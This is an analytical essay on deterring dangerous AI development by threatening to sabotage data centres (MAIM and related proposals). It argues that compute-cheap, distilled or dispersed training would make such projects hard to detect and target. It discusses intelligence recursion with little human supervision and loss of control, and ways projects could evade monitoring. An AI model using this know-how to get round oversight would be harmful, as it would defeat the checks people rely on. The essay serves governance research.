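# Sabotage as deterrence when dangerous AI needs little compute

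## Proposals to stop dangerous AI by attacking its data centres

Since 2023 several writers on AI policy have proposed that states deter the most dangerous kinds of AI development by threatening to attack the data centres where it happens, with means ranging from hacking to missiles. The writers disagree about who should make the threat and what should trigger it, but they all assume that the targets are a small number of enormous, expensive buildings full of specialised chips. That assumption holds reasonably well for the leading AI projects of 2026, but it would hold much less well if somebody found a way to build a dangerous system on a modest amount of hardware, or on hardware scattered over many ordinary sites.

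### What happens inside a data centre

Developers train an AI model by using software to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the model performs well on a huge body of examples. Once training ends, the weights are in effect the model, and anyone who has the file containing them can copy it. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Training can take months, and machines break down in that time, so developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which they can resume.

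Both jobs run on AI chips, processors that do very many multiplications and additions at once. Each such operation is a FLOP, and analysts usually measure a training run's size by its total FLOP. "Compute" means both the hardware and the work it does. Because chips differ, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at peak speed for a hundred days, would perform nearly 10^27 FLOP, though real runs fall well short of this because chips spend time waiting for data. A thousand H100-equivalents would need about 27 years to do the same work. This is why CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the current route to breakthrough AI as gathering specialised chips in massive data centres.

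### Deterrence and compellence

The proposals use terms from military strategy, many of which David Abecassis explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California. He describes deterrence as giving an act consequences that make another party prefer not to do it. The deterrer makes known which act will trigger a response, called the red line, and threatens to respond if it is crossed. His main example is Taiwan. The United States keeps its exact intentions vague, but the implicit red line is a large-scale Chinese attack on the island, and the implicit threat is military intervention along with severe economic damage.

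Deterrence by denial makes an act likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally or someone locks a bicycle. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would leave the other side worse off even if the act succeeded. For example, the threat of economic sanctions can't stop an invading army, but it may persuade a government that conquest isn't worth it.

Compellence, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling, means forcing someone to stop or undo something they have already begun. By October 1962 Soviet missiles were already in Cuba, so the United States could no longer deter the Soviet Union from putting them there. It used a naval blockade and the threat of harsher action to try to compel their removal. Strategists usually consider compellence harder than deterrence because the target has to back down in public, whereas a state that yields to deterrence can say it never meant to act.

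AI blurs the distinction between deterrence and compellence. A threat to wreck a data centre to stop its owner doing some kind of research is deterrence if the research has not started and compellence if it is under way. Outsiders who cannot see into the building may not know which they are attempting.

### The 2023 call for airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known early proposal in a 2023 op-ed for TIME. He co-founded MIRI and believes humanity would probably not survive the creation of AI smarter than humans. He called for an international agreement to halt the development of frontier AI, meaning models at or beyond the current limit of capability. If a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, he argued, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted by MIRI).

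In this scheme, a strike is a form of policing by states that act together and have themselves given up the activity they forbid to others. (MIRI has since proposed its own international agreement, with chip controls as a main part.) Abecassis notes that the idea assumes there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can watch for and interrupt, and that interrupting it prevents smarter-than-human systems. This means someone has to notice the rogue site in time, and that losing the site has to end the attempt.

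### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most debated proposal does not need a treaty to begin. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting supremacy, so powers will threaten to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anybody advises it. It recommends making the expectation of sabotage explicit and orderly enough that nobody tries to gain such supremacy. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

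Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning and answer critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They first consider a world where only one state has superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. That state would have superhuman scientists and engineers working on weapons, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. They think the pace at which it could keep producing new weapons matters more than any single weapon. Rivals could not rely on promises of restraint. In their example, American assurances would not reassure Russia.

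They think the most likely way to gain such a lead is an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Because people would supervise very little of the work, the builder would also be likely to lose control of the result, so even its allies would have reason to object. Given these motives and how easy today's AI projects are to damage, a government considering a bid for such a lead should expect somebody to sabotage it. If the government reasons that way, it will not make the bid.

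American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could pull decisively ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI takes over AI research, could make a gap of months unbridgeable, and that leading companies are planning for one. No laboratory has yet handed all of its research to AI, so there is no precedent to show whether this would happen. Governments' fear that it could happen may still be enough for deterrence.

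The threatened attacks, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call maiming attacks, form an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, which a state uses to learn how far its rival has got, and rises through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. MIRI gives two reasons for escalating in steps: the target gets several chances to back down, and an attacker unsure whether a mild method will work can try it before a drastic one. The sabotage and strikes aim to make the project fail, which is denial, while an attack on a country's other assets is punishment.

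The proposal supplements the ladder with measures to keep the stand-off calm. States would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike need not kill many people. They would also open the sites to some form of inspection, keep talking about which activities they find intolerable, and avoid fortifying their own projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. The threat of sabotage is also meant to give each side leverage to demand the inspections.

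The nuclear analogy is misleading in one respect, because MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on preemption. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that it therefore matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur, since developers who expect anonymous sabotage still expect their project to fail. Their aim is also more modest than the name suggests. They want MAIM to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a verifiable regime.

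Abecassis challenges the forecasting half of the argument by asking why, if states have such strong reasons to stop one another, there was no sign in April 2025 of threats or sabotage beyond export controls. The absence of sabotage from the news proves little, because covert sabotage would leave few signs. The absence of threats is harder to explain, because a threat cannot deter a state that never hears it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that the idea of MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may well be right about the direction, but when they wrote, MAIM described a situation they expected more than one that governments had openly acknowledged.

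### The builder's choice

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a sharper objection from Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, just as it would if it defied the threat and suffered a maiming attack, so it has no clear reason to give in.

A little notation makes the point easier to handle. Suppose a builder values success at G and pays C for the project. It puts the chance that sabotage defeats the project at p, and the chance of some further punishment, which would do harm H, at q. Ignoring its attitude to risk, it goes ahead if

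(1 − p) × G > C + q × H.

Pure denial sets H at zero, so it deters only through p, the probability that sabotage succeeds. If the builder thinks the prize is worth a hundred times the cost of the project, sabotage needs a more than 99 per cent chance of success before the builder gives up. The ratio is invented, but people who speak of permanent world dominance presumably have a larger one in mind. Real governments are often more cautious than the formula implies. MIRI grants that risk-averse leaders might not attempt a project that would probably fail, even where the expected value favoured it, and adds that fear of a rival could push them to try.

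Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the builder carries on. The threat is greatest for the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so it steers the builder towards safer ones. It also forces the builder to spend on protection what it would have spent on research, which raises C. And a state that fortifies its project and ignores every warning has shown its rivals what it intends, so they could "justifiably consider sober next steps." Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe any state would continue at all costs in the face of such a response.

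This is a fair defence, and it changes the standard for success, since the threat can do some good without stopping the project. But much of the defence depends on the project being large. Protecting a giant campus against sabotage is expensive, while hiding a few racks of chips may cost very little, and a builder who can hide doesn't need to reveal its intentions by fortifying a site. The "next steps" sound like punishment (H).

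### Planning for a Chinese breakthrough

By 2026 the idea had reached CNAS, a mainstream Washington think tank. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, asks how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would change the contest between the United States and China. He defines AGI as AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists, without predicting whether it will arrive, and examines the choices the two governments would face when both are pursuing AGI, when one is close to it, when one has it, and when both do.

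One of his recommendations is an exercise in which American officials would work out when and how they might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, which falls short of advising an attack. He also says Washington should find technically sophisticated ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first.

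Stokes worries about a "surprise technological breakthrough" in China, a phrase that TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes from the study. According to the same account, the state that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and Stokes thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." The final option is missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian report on the study, he considers cyberattacks safer because states have to some extent come to accept them as normal practice below the threshold of war. He also observes, in the same report, that conventional munitions can destroy data centres, and that bombing them would cross a line that the United States and China have never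 crossed.

Headlines typically focused on the bombing, as in Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism." That reaction is at least some evidence of how Beijing would receive the threat. A state outraged by a warning may still heed it, but it is less likely to treat the exchange as the start of a stabilising conversation.

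Two of Stokes's judgements raise difficulties for MAIM. He argues that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance. The state would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a tolerable cost, and sometimes this might not work. If governments came to agree, the prize G would shrink and threats would deter more easily, but governments would also have less reason to risk a war over it. CNAS also warns that the emergence of AGI might be neither discrete nor observable, which would make it hard for a strike planner to choose when to act. And a breakthrough that surprises foreign intelligence could well have come from a better method, in which case it may have happened somewhere that isn't on the target list.

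### What the target has to look like

Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge how much the threat of sabotage depends on physical facts about today's AI. They write that frontier development requires "billions of dollars' worth of hardware" and takes place in data centres "so large and heat-emitting that they cannot easily be placed underground," where they would be safer from ordinary bombs. The best AI hardware depends on supply chains "so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years." They add that security at most laboratories is lax enough for well-resourced states to access their secrets, and that fixing all of this would take time and effort that a company in a race can hardly spare.

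Large data centres above ground are also visible in satellite images, along with their power lines and cooling plant, so a rival can identify possible targets even if its spies have learned nothing.

*Data Center Warfare*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, looks at the same features from the defender's side. It says that if much of an economy came to depend on a few dozen very large campuses, planners would have to protect them against sabotage, cyberattack and conventional strikes. Most American and Chinese sites are in their own country, which shields them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Concentration makes the sites worth attacking, but it does not make an attack on a nuclear power's territory less serious.

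Expense limits the number of builders and slows the replacement of whatever an attacker destroys. Bulk and heat make the site easy to find and hard to shelter. The fragile supply chain gives an attacker a way to hurt the project without touching the site, and it prolongs rebuilding after an attack. A compute-cheap system, meaning a dangerously capable AI that somebody could train on at most about a thousand H100-equivalents, would weaken all these advantages for the attacker. Dispersed training, in which hardware at several sites works on one model over ordinary networks, would weaken only some of them, because the builder would still need to buy a great many chips, though no single building would hold them all.

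In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention a far future in which AI needs fewer computational resources, and suggest AI-assisted inspection as a way to cope with it. Automated inspectors could in principle examine more places than human ones, and perhaps reveal less of what they found to a foreign government. But inspections would still require knowing where to look and getting permission to enter. How far off that future is depends on how little compute a dangerous system could need, and estimates of that differ widely.

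### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis turns the general theory of deterrence, for which he draws partly on the strategist Michael Mazarr, into a checklist. With "the builder" for the party under threat, the seven conditions in MIRI's essay come to this:

1. The builder cannot take the unwanted step without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate it clearly.
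4. The builder believes that the deterrer is able to carry out the threat.
5. The builder believes that the deterrer is willing to carry it out, in spite of what doing so would cost.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the builder's potential net gain.
7. The builder responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

The last of these requires only that the builder consider consequences when it decides, not that it be perfectly rational. But where private firms do the work, a government may hardly be deciding at all. Abecassis suggests that it might let them continue for fear that any interference would spoil its chance of winning.

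He thinks MAIM does worst on the red line, which he finds unclear and hard to monitor. He also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, so the threat would have to rely on punishment severe enough to outweigh the benefits of succeeding. Hendrycks and Khoja do not accept the checklist as it stands. They define deterrence as any shaping of another party's perception of risk, and they see an exact line announced in advance as one tool among several, including deliberate vagueness and continuing talks. American generals have never said precisely how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. The example counts against a strict reading of the requirement for clear communication. It is less relevant to monitoring, because a country can tell without inspections that its power grid has gone down.

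Abecassis proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of compute in data centres, where outsiders have something to count. This looks like an improvement for large projects, but it ties deterrence to hardware more tightly than MAIM does. A red line at an intelligence recursion would apply to a recursion on a thousand chips, if anyone detected it, but a project that small would never cross a line drawn at large concentrations of compute.

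## How little compute a dangerous system might need

A threat of sabotage can stabilize relations between rivals only if they can monitor one another's AI projects and damage them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, think both conditions probably hold while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, "but this situation could change." It is hard to say how soon, because nobody has yet built the kind of system MAIM is meant to prevent or measured how much compute it needs. The evidence is indirect and comes from the falling amount of compute needed to match older models, estimates of how much computing a human brain does, and cases where one model learned from another using little compute.

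### Finding, training and running

A developer needs compute to find a method, usually through many experiments, most of which fail. It needs more to train a system with that method, and more again to run enough copies, fast enough, to matter. The amounts can differ enormously between these steps. For example, one well-known image recognition network needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times more (Carlsmith 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*).

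The compute needed to run a dangerous AI depends on the kind of danger. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that one or a few AIs able to do science as well as John von Neumann could probably arrange the release of a new pandemic. The fear behind MAIM is that a state will produce new weapons faster than its rivals can respond, which would presumably take a great many copies of such an AI. A project could therefore have enough chips to train the AI but too few to run the copies it would need to dominate anyone, at least until it got more.

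The table shows what training alone requires for runs of two sizes. The larger run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as the biggest known runs of 2025, and the smaller uses 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth as much. Each H100 is assumed to achieve 40 per cent of its peak speed and draw about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

| Training run | Hardware | Time | Power |
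|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | about 145 days | 140 megawatts |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 H100s | about 40 years | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 H100s | about 29 days | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | about 5 years | 22 kilowatts |

One proposed international agreement would allow at most sixteen unmonitored chips at a single site. The table ignores memory limits, which rule out the largest models on the smallest clusters. It also makes the smaller builder look much further behind than it has to be. A thousand H100s running for a year would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 40 times less than the larger run, rather than 500 times less.

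### Steady gains in efficiency

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time, because developers find better algorithms and training data. If this continues, a small site will eventually be enough to train a system that today requires a giant site.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the rate. The authors, from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

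C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same C falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). For the most capable models, Δb was about 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. The compute requirement therefore fell about sixfold each year.

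By the same numbers, a builder with equally good methods but 500 times less compute would trail by about 1.04 units of capability (0.168 × ln 500). That is roughly the gap between GPT-4, which scores 1.60 on this scale, and the strongest version of GPT-5, which scores 2.65.

Sixfold is the central estimate in a range that runs from no yearly gain to a fiftyfold one. The first two Llama generations imply a yearly gain of four or five times, while Llama 3.1 implies twenty times, and Ho and colleagues cannot explain the discrepancy. When they follow the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rises to ninefold, with a range of threefold to fortyfold. They also assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale, because they lack the data to test this.

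Other estimates don't narrow the range much. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published figures whose error bars run from 1.1x to 300x a year. Its author's best guess is 10x, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x, though he admits his guess might change from day to day. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a widely used knowledge test, which implies an annual gain of two to five times.

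The highest estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of many capability levels, the analysis finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and fits a line through them. The median rate for models from 2023 to 2025 is 16x a year, and an average that weights the levels by the author's judgement gives about 60x. An earlier, much-cited paper found 3x a year for 2012 to 2023, but it considered only the first, largest stage of training.

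Catch-up progress is close to what matters for sabotage because it describes how soon someone with less hardware can match an existing system. But it is measured by test scores, and a small model tuned for tests may match a larger one's score without being as useful or as dangerous. One critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gave several reasons to think the result was an overestimate, but accepted that these did not affect the part of the analysis limited to the first stage of training. The author's forecast for the following year was lower, at 20x, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x.

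Byrnes doubts that training has become more efficient so quickly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. This estimate excludes the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models (LLMs), which he regards as a large one-off gain. He attributes much of the remaining gain to better data and to fitting software to particular hardware. Gains from fitting software to hardware are limited because nobody can use more than 100 per cent of a chip.

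Byrnes's test case is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, once a leading model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Anyone can now train it in three hours on eight H100s for about $73, while training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might come from 6x cheaper hardware, 5x better learning algorithms, 2.5x better engineering and 8x better data. Without the hardware, the saving is a factor of 100 in seven years, or a little under a doubling each year. He says that he has never trained an LLM and that the breakdown is a rough check.

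These rates imply very different waits before 10^24 FLOP could do the work of 5 × 10^26:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Years to close a 500-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | Byrnes's breakdown of nanochat | 9.4 |
| 3x | earlier estimate for 2012–2023 | 5.7 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.5 |
| 10x | Epoch AI, author's best guess | 2.7 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 2.2 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 1.5 |

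The time is counted from when someone first trains the dangerous system. If training that first system takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP instead, the gap is 5,000-fold, and closing it at 6x a year takes about 4.8 years. Nobody can be confident that any of these rates will last that long.

Steady progress is the least troubling route for defenders of MAIM, because the first dangerous system would still come out of a large data centre, where a rival could watch for it and perhaps stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja only want to hold off destabilising projects for some years. They might have that much time if the compute requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, but if it falls by a factor of 60, a second builder could need only a thousand chips within eighteen months of the first success.

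### A new paradigm based on the brain

A method unlike today's would bring a more abrupt change. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects superintelligence to come from such a method and to need so little compute that the first such system could be trained without a giant data centre.

Byrnes thinks LLMs, however large they become, will never be able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without anyone stepping in to keep the project on track. People can do this, so some algorithm can too. He attributes the ability mostly to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. He argues that the design has to be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.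 From this he infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has yet discovered.

He guesses that one consumer gaming chip would be enough to run a human-level system at human speed and to train it from scratch. Elsewhere in the essay, he puts the training compute at a thousandth of what LLMs used in 2022. If a large run in 2022 took roughly 10^24 FLOP, his estimate comes to 10^21 FLOP. A thousand H100s would finish that in under an hour, and sixteen H100s would finish it in less than two days.

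Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of parties around the world could train such a system once the method was known. He also expects little warning, since getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years of calendar time. If he is right, there might be no large project to threaten at any stage.

The best independent evidence on the hardware is the report Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. One of his methods counts the signals that pass between brain cells. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between its cells, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. If imitating the effect of each signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, imitating them all takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. After comparing this with other methods,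 Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thinks there is an under 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

The first of those figures is the peak speed of a single H100, and the second would take a million of them. Carlsmith says the science is far from settled and that the experts he consulted may lean towards low estimates. In his 2023 essay, Byrnes gives an even lower estimate, with 75 per cent odds that a gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level system at human speed. He also thinks what a brain has learned amounts to at most about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which such a PC could hold.

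One reply to Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that graphics chips only reach their advertised speeds on dense blocks of arithmetic, whereas activity in the brain is sparse, with most connections silent at any moment. A chip whose advertised speed matches the brain's may therefore do much worse when it imitates what the brain does. Byrnes expects to recover the loss by reproducing what the brain's algorithm achieves without simulating its cells, but whether that works depends on an algorithm nobody has found.

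Carlsmith's figure is for running a brain-like system, and he does not estimate the compute needed to train one. Assuming that the system learns as efficiently as a person gives a rough estimate. Thirty years of learning is about a billion seconds, which at 10^15 FLOP per second comes to 10^24 FLOP, the size of the smaller run in the hardware table. A thousand H100s could do it in a month.

LLMs learn far less efficiently than brains. Byrnes notes that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times higher for LLMs than for brains, and says he has no good explanation. If a system that needed as much compute to run as the brain had an LLM's ratio, training it would take around 10^31 FLOP, about 20,000 times the largest run in the table. So even if the brain's speed is modest, training such a system with little compute requires someone to discover how the brain learns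 so much from so little.

Byrnes argues that such a powerful method could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He grants that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare. But he points out that mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and the eventual proof could still be short. Nobody understands how the cortex works either, after decades of study and billions of dollars.

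This makes it reasonable to think better algorithms exist, but it gives little indication of whether anyone will find one soon. Byrnes suggests AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but doesn't put much weight on those numbers.

The claim that very little research would separate a promising method from superintelligence looks weaker. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, says in a reply to *Foom and Doom 1* that he does not find the arguments for it compelling. He thinks AI researcher Paul Christiano's older arguments for gradual progress apply to new paradigms as well as to LLMs. On that view, people would build weaker versions of the new system first, and those would attract attention and money before anyone reached superintelligence. Byrnes answers that gradual progress needs some bottleneck that keeps holding the method back after it starts to look impressive. He cannot think of one, but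 that is fairly weak evidence about a technology nobody has built.

Much of this criticism does not refute the part of the argument that matters most for deterrence. Even if LLMs reach superintelligence first, a method that needs less compute may still exist, and the LLMs might find it. Byrnes considers this possibility but expects LLMs to be only useful tools in the search. If he is wrong, the search might take place at the large sites that MAIM would threaten.

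### Learning from an existing model

A third way to train a model with little compute is to build on one that somebody else used a lot of compute to train. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model a little further. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher).

Distillation can save a lot of compute. An Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer weights. Training it took about 3 per cent of the compute used to train its teacher. The same essay argues that better data, including data generated by other models, accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimates because the compute used in such a model's own training run is only part of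 the compute behind its abilities.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is the most famous case of cheap training, but people often misread its figures. Its December 2024 report on the V3 model gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The report says this sum excludes earlier research and the experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and, since it uses a rental price, the cost of buying a cluster. The sum therefore covers training, the second of the three quantities, but not finding the method.

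DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), using 37 billion of the model's weights on each one. By the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for just under two months, and a thousand chips would have taken about four. The amount of hardware that defines a low-compute system was therefore already enough to train a competitive model in 2024, though nobody has shown that V3 is dangerous in the relevant sense.

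DeepSeek later reported that its reasoning model, R1, cost $294,000 to train. That figure covers only the additional training on top of the base model, V3, and excludes the cost of V3 itself. The company then fine-tuned smaller models released by other companies on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. This process, called distillation, produced a better 32-billion-weight model than training one of the same size to reason through its own trial and error. A small builder can therefore gain more from access to a strong teacher model than from extra computing.

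A student model that needs little compute depends on a teacher that needed a lot, which partly supports the case for sabotage. If the threat of sabotage stops everyone from training the first dangerous system, nobody can distil it. Distillation may also fail to make a student much more capable than its teacher, although Epoch AI suggests that data written by models can help with this. But the threat has to work the first time. Once others have a dangerous model's weights or a large body of its outputs, they can still use them after the site that trained it is destroyed.

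### Training across many sites

All three routes reduce the total compute a builder needs, whereas dispersed training leaves the total roughly the same and spreads it over more buildings.

In ordinary training, thousands of chips hold copies of the same model, and each copy works on different examples. After every step, the chips combine their adjustments so the copies stay identical. Because a step may last only seconds and the adjustments can be as large as the model, developers prefer to keep the chips close together, with very fast connections between them.

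DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each group of chips train its own copy of a model for hundreds of steps before exchanging any data. In their tests, training with eight groups worked as well this way as when the groups communicated after every step, and the groups exchanged about 500 times less data. The models were small, and copies drift further apart the longer they train separately, so success with eight groups did not guarantee success with hundreds.

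The company Prime Intellect tried a related approach on a larger scale in late 2024. It trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s at a time on three continents. Groups of chips exchanged updates once every hundred steps and compressed each number to a quarter of its usual size, which together cut the traffic 400-fold. The chips spent 83 to 96 per cent of the time computing, and the figure was lowest when the sites were farthest apart, so communication slowed training only modestly, at least for a model of that size.

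Covenant-72B, a 2026 project, trained a model with 72 billion weights on hardware that volunteers contributed over the internet. Volunteers could join or leave as they liked, and the developers called it the largest training run of this kind. It used about 1.1 trillion tokens, which implies nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. This is about a thousandth of the larger run in the hardware table, and a thousand H100s in one building could have done it in two weeks. The same chips could have trained INTELLECT-1 in less than two days. The published runs over the internet are small, so they don't show that anyone could train a frontier model this way.

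Frontier developers have a different reason to spread out, because enough electricity is hard to find in one place. In a separate 2025 analysis, Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt training run divided among about two dozen sites, joined by dedicated fibre-optic links over thousands of kilometres, and judged it technically feasible. An attacker would have more targets, but each would be easy to find because it would still draw hundreds of megawatts.

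Small size makes a project harder to identify, while dispersal makes it harder to destroy. A project that needs a thousand chips can sit in one ordinary building, and a single attack could destroy all of it if the attacker knew where it was. But the attacker would have a long list of suspects, because many organisations can afford that much hardware. If a builder instead spreads 100,000 chips over a hundred sites, the loss of one site destroys about 1 per cent of its capacity. But it still has to buy all those chips and supply them with about 140 megawatts, so few organisations could attempt it, and outsiders could trace the purchases. Only a project that was both small and dispersed would deny an attacker both a short list of suspects and a single target.

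### Why the largest sites may still matter

The strongest evidence against a dangerous system needing little compute is how much the leading companies spend on hardware. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, enough to power more than 600,000 H100s at the rate used above. Companies with some of the best AI researchers in the world would hardly spend so much if they knew how to get the same results from a thousand chips. They do have other reasons to buy chips, since they need many of them to serve customers and every gain in efficiency also helps the companies with the most chips. The spending is still good evidence about what they know now, but weaker evidence against a method they haven't found.

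Some gains in efficiency may also be available only to large builders. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as described by Epoch AI, compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of over 20,000 times. If this is typical, part of the measured progress comes from companies building larger models with the same few inventions, and a builder that stays small would gain less from them.

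The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the largest figure deserves little trust. 10^24 FLOP is also above the scale at which the 20,000-fold gain is supposed to appear. The pattern is evidence against superintelligence on a gaming PC, at least with methods that scale as the Transformer does, but it is less reassuring about a thousand H100s.

In models of an intelligence recursion, the outcome depends on how much software progress a given increase in research effort produces. Each round of improvement speeds up the next if that return is above a certain threshold, and otherwise progress slows down. Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. If the biggest software gains require larger training runs, a recursion confined to a small cluster could stall for lack of chips, however clever its automated researchers were. Epoch AI takes this argument seriously but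 calls the evidence for it shaky, and adds that automated researchers might find ways around the shortage.

Finding the method may also take a lot of compute. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever algorithms would never have appeared without cheap computing, because researchers find them by trial and error and only later explain them as insights. The history of LLMs offers some support for this. Until 2022, developers made their models too large for the amount of data they used, and Byrnes thinks the mistake lasted partly because discovering it required a series of very large training runs. Epoch AI has estimated that most of the compute OpenAI paid for in 2024 to develop its models went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of released ones.

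There are many small clusters, and Byrnes notes that people do far more tinkering on small machines than on giant ones, so a start-up or a university group could well be the first to find a method that scales differently. If he is right, the expensive experiments at large companies mainly show what it takes to improve LLMs. The commenter's view implies that the discovery probably needs a large site even when the finished method does not, so a threat against such sites could delay it. But the experiments only have to succeed once, and after that anyone who learns the method can train a system without repeating them.

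## Setting a red line and choosing a target

A government that threatens to stop a dangerous AI project has to know when one has started and which building to attack. Both are fairly easy with a frontier campus. But from outside, a building that holds a thousand H100s looks much the same whether the chips are training a forbidden system or serving a cloud company's customers.

### Where the line could go

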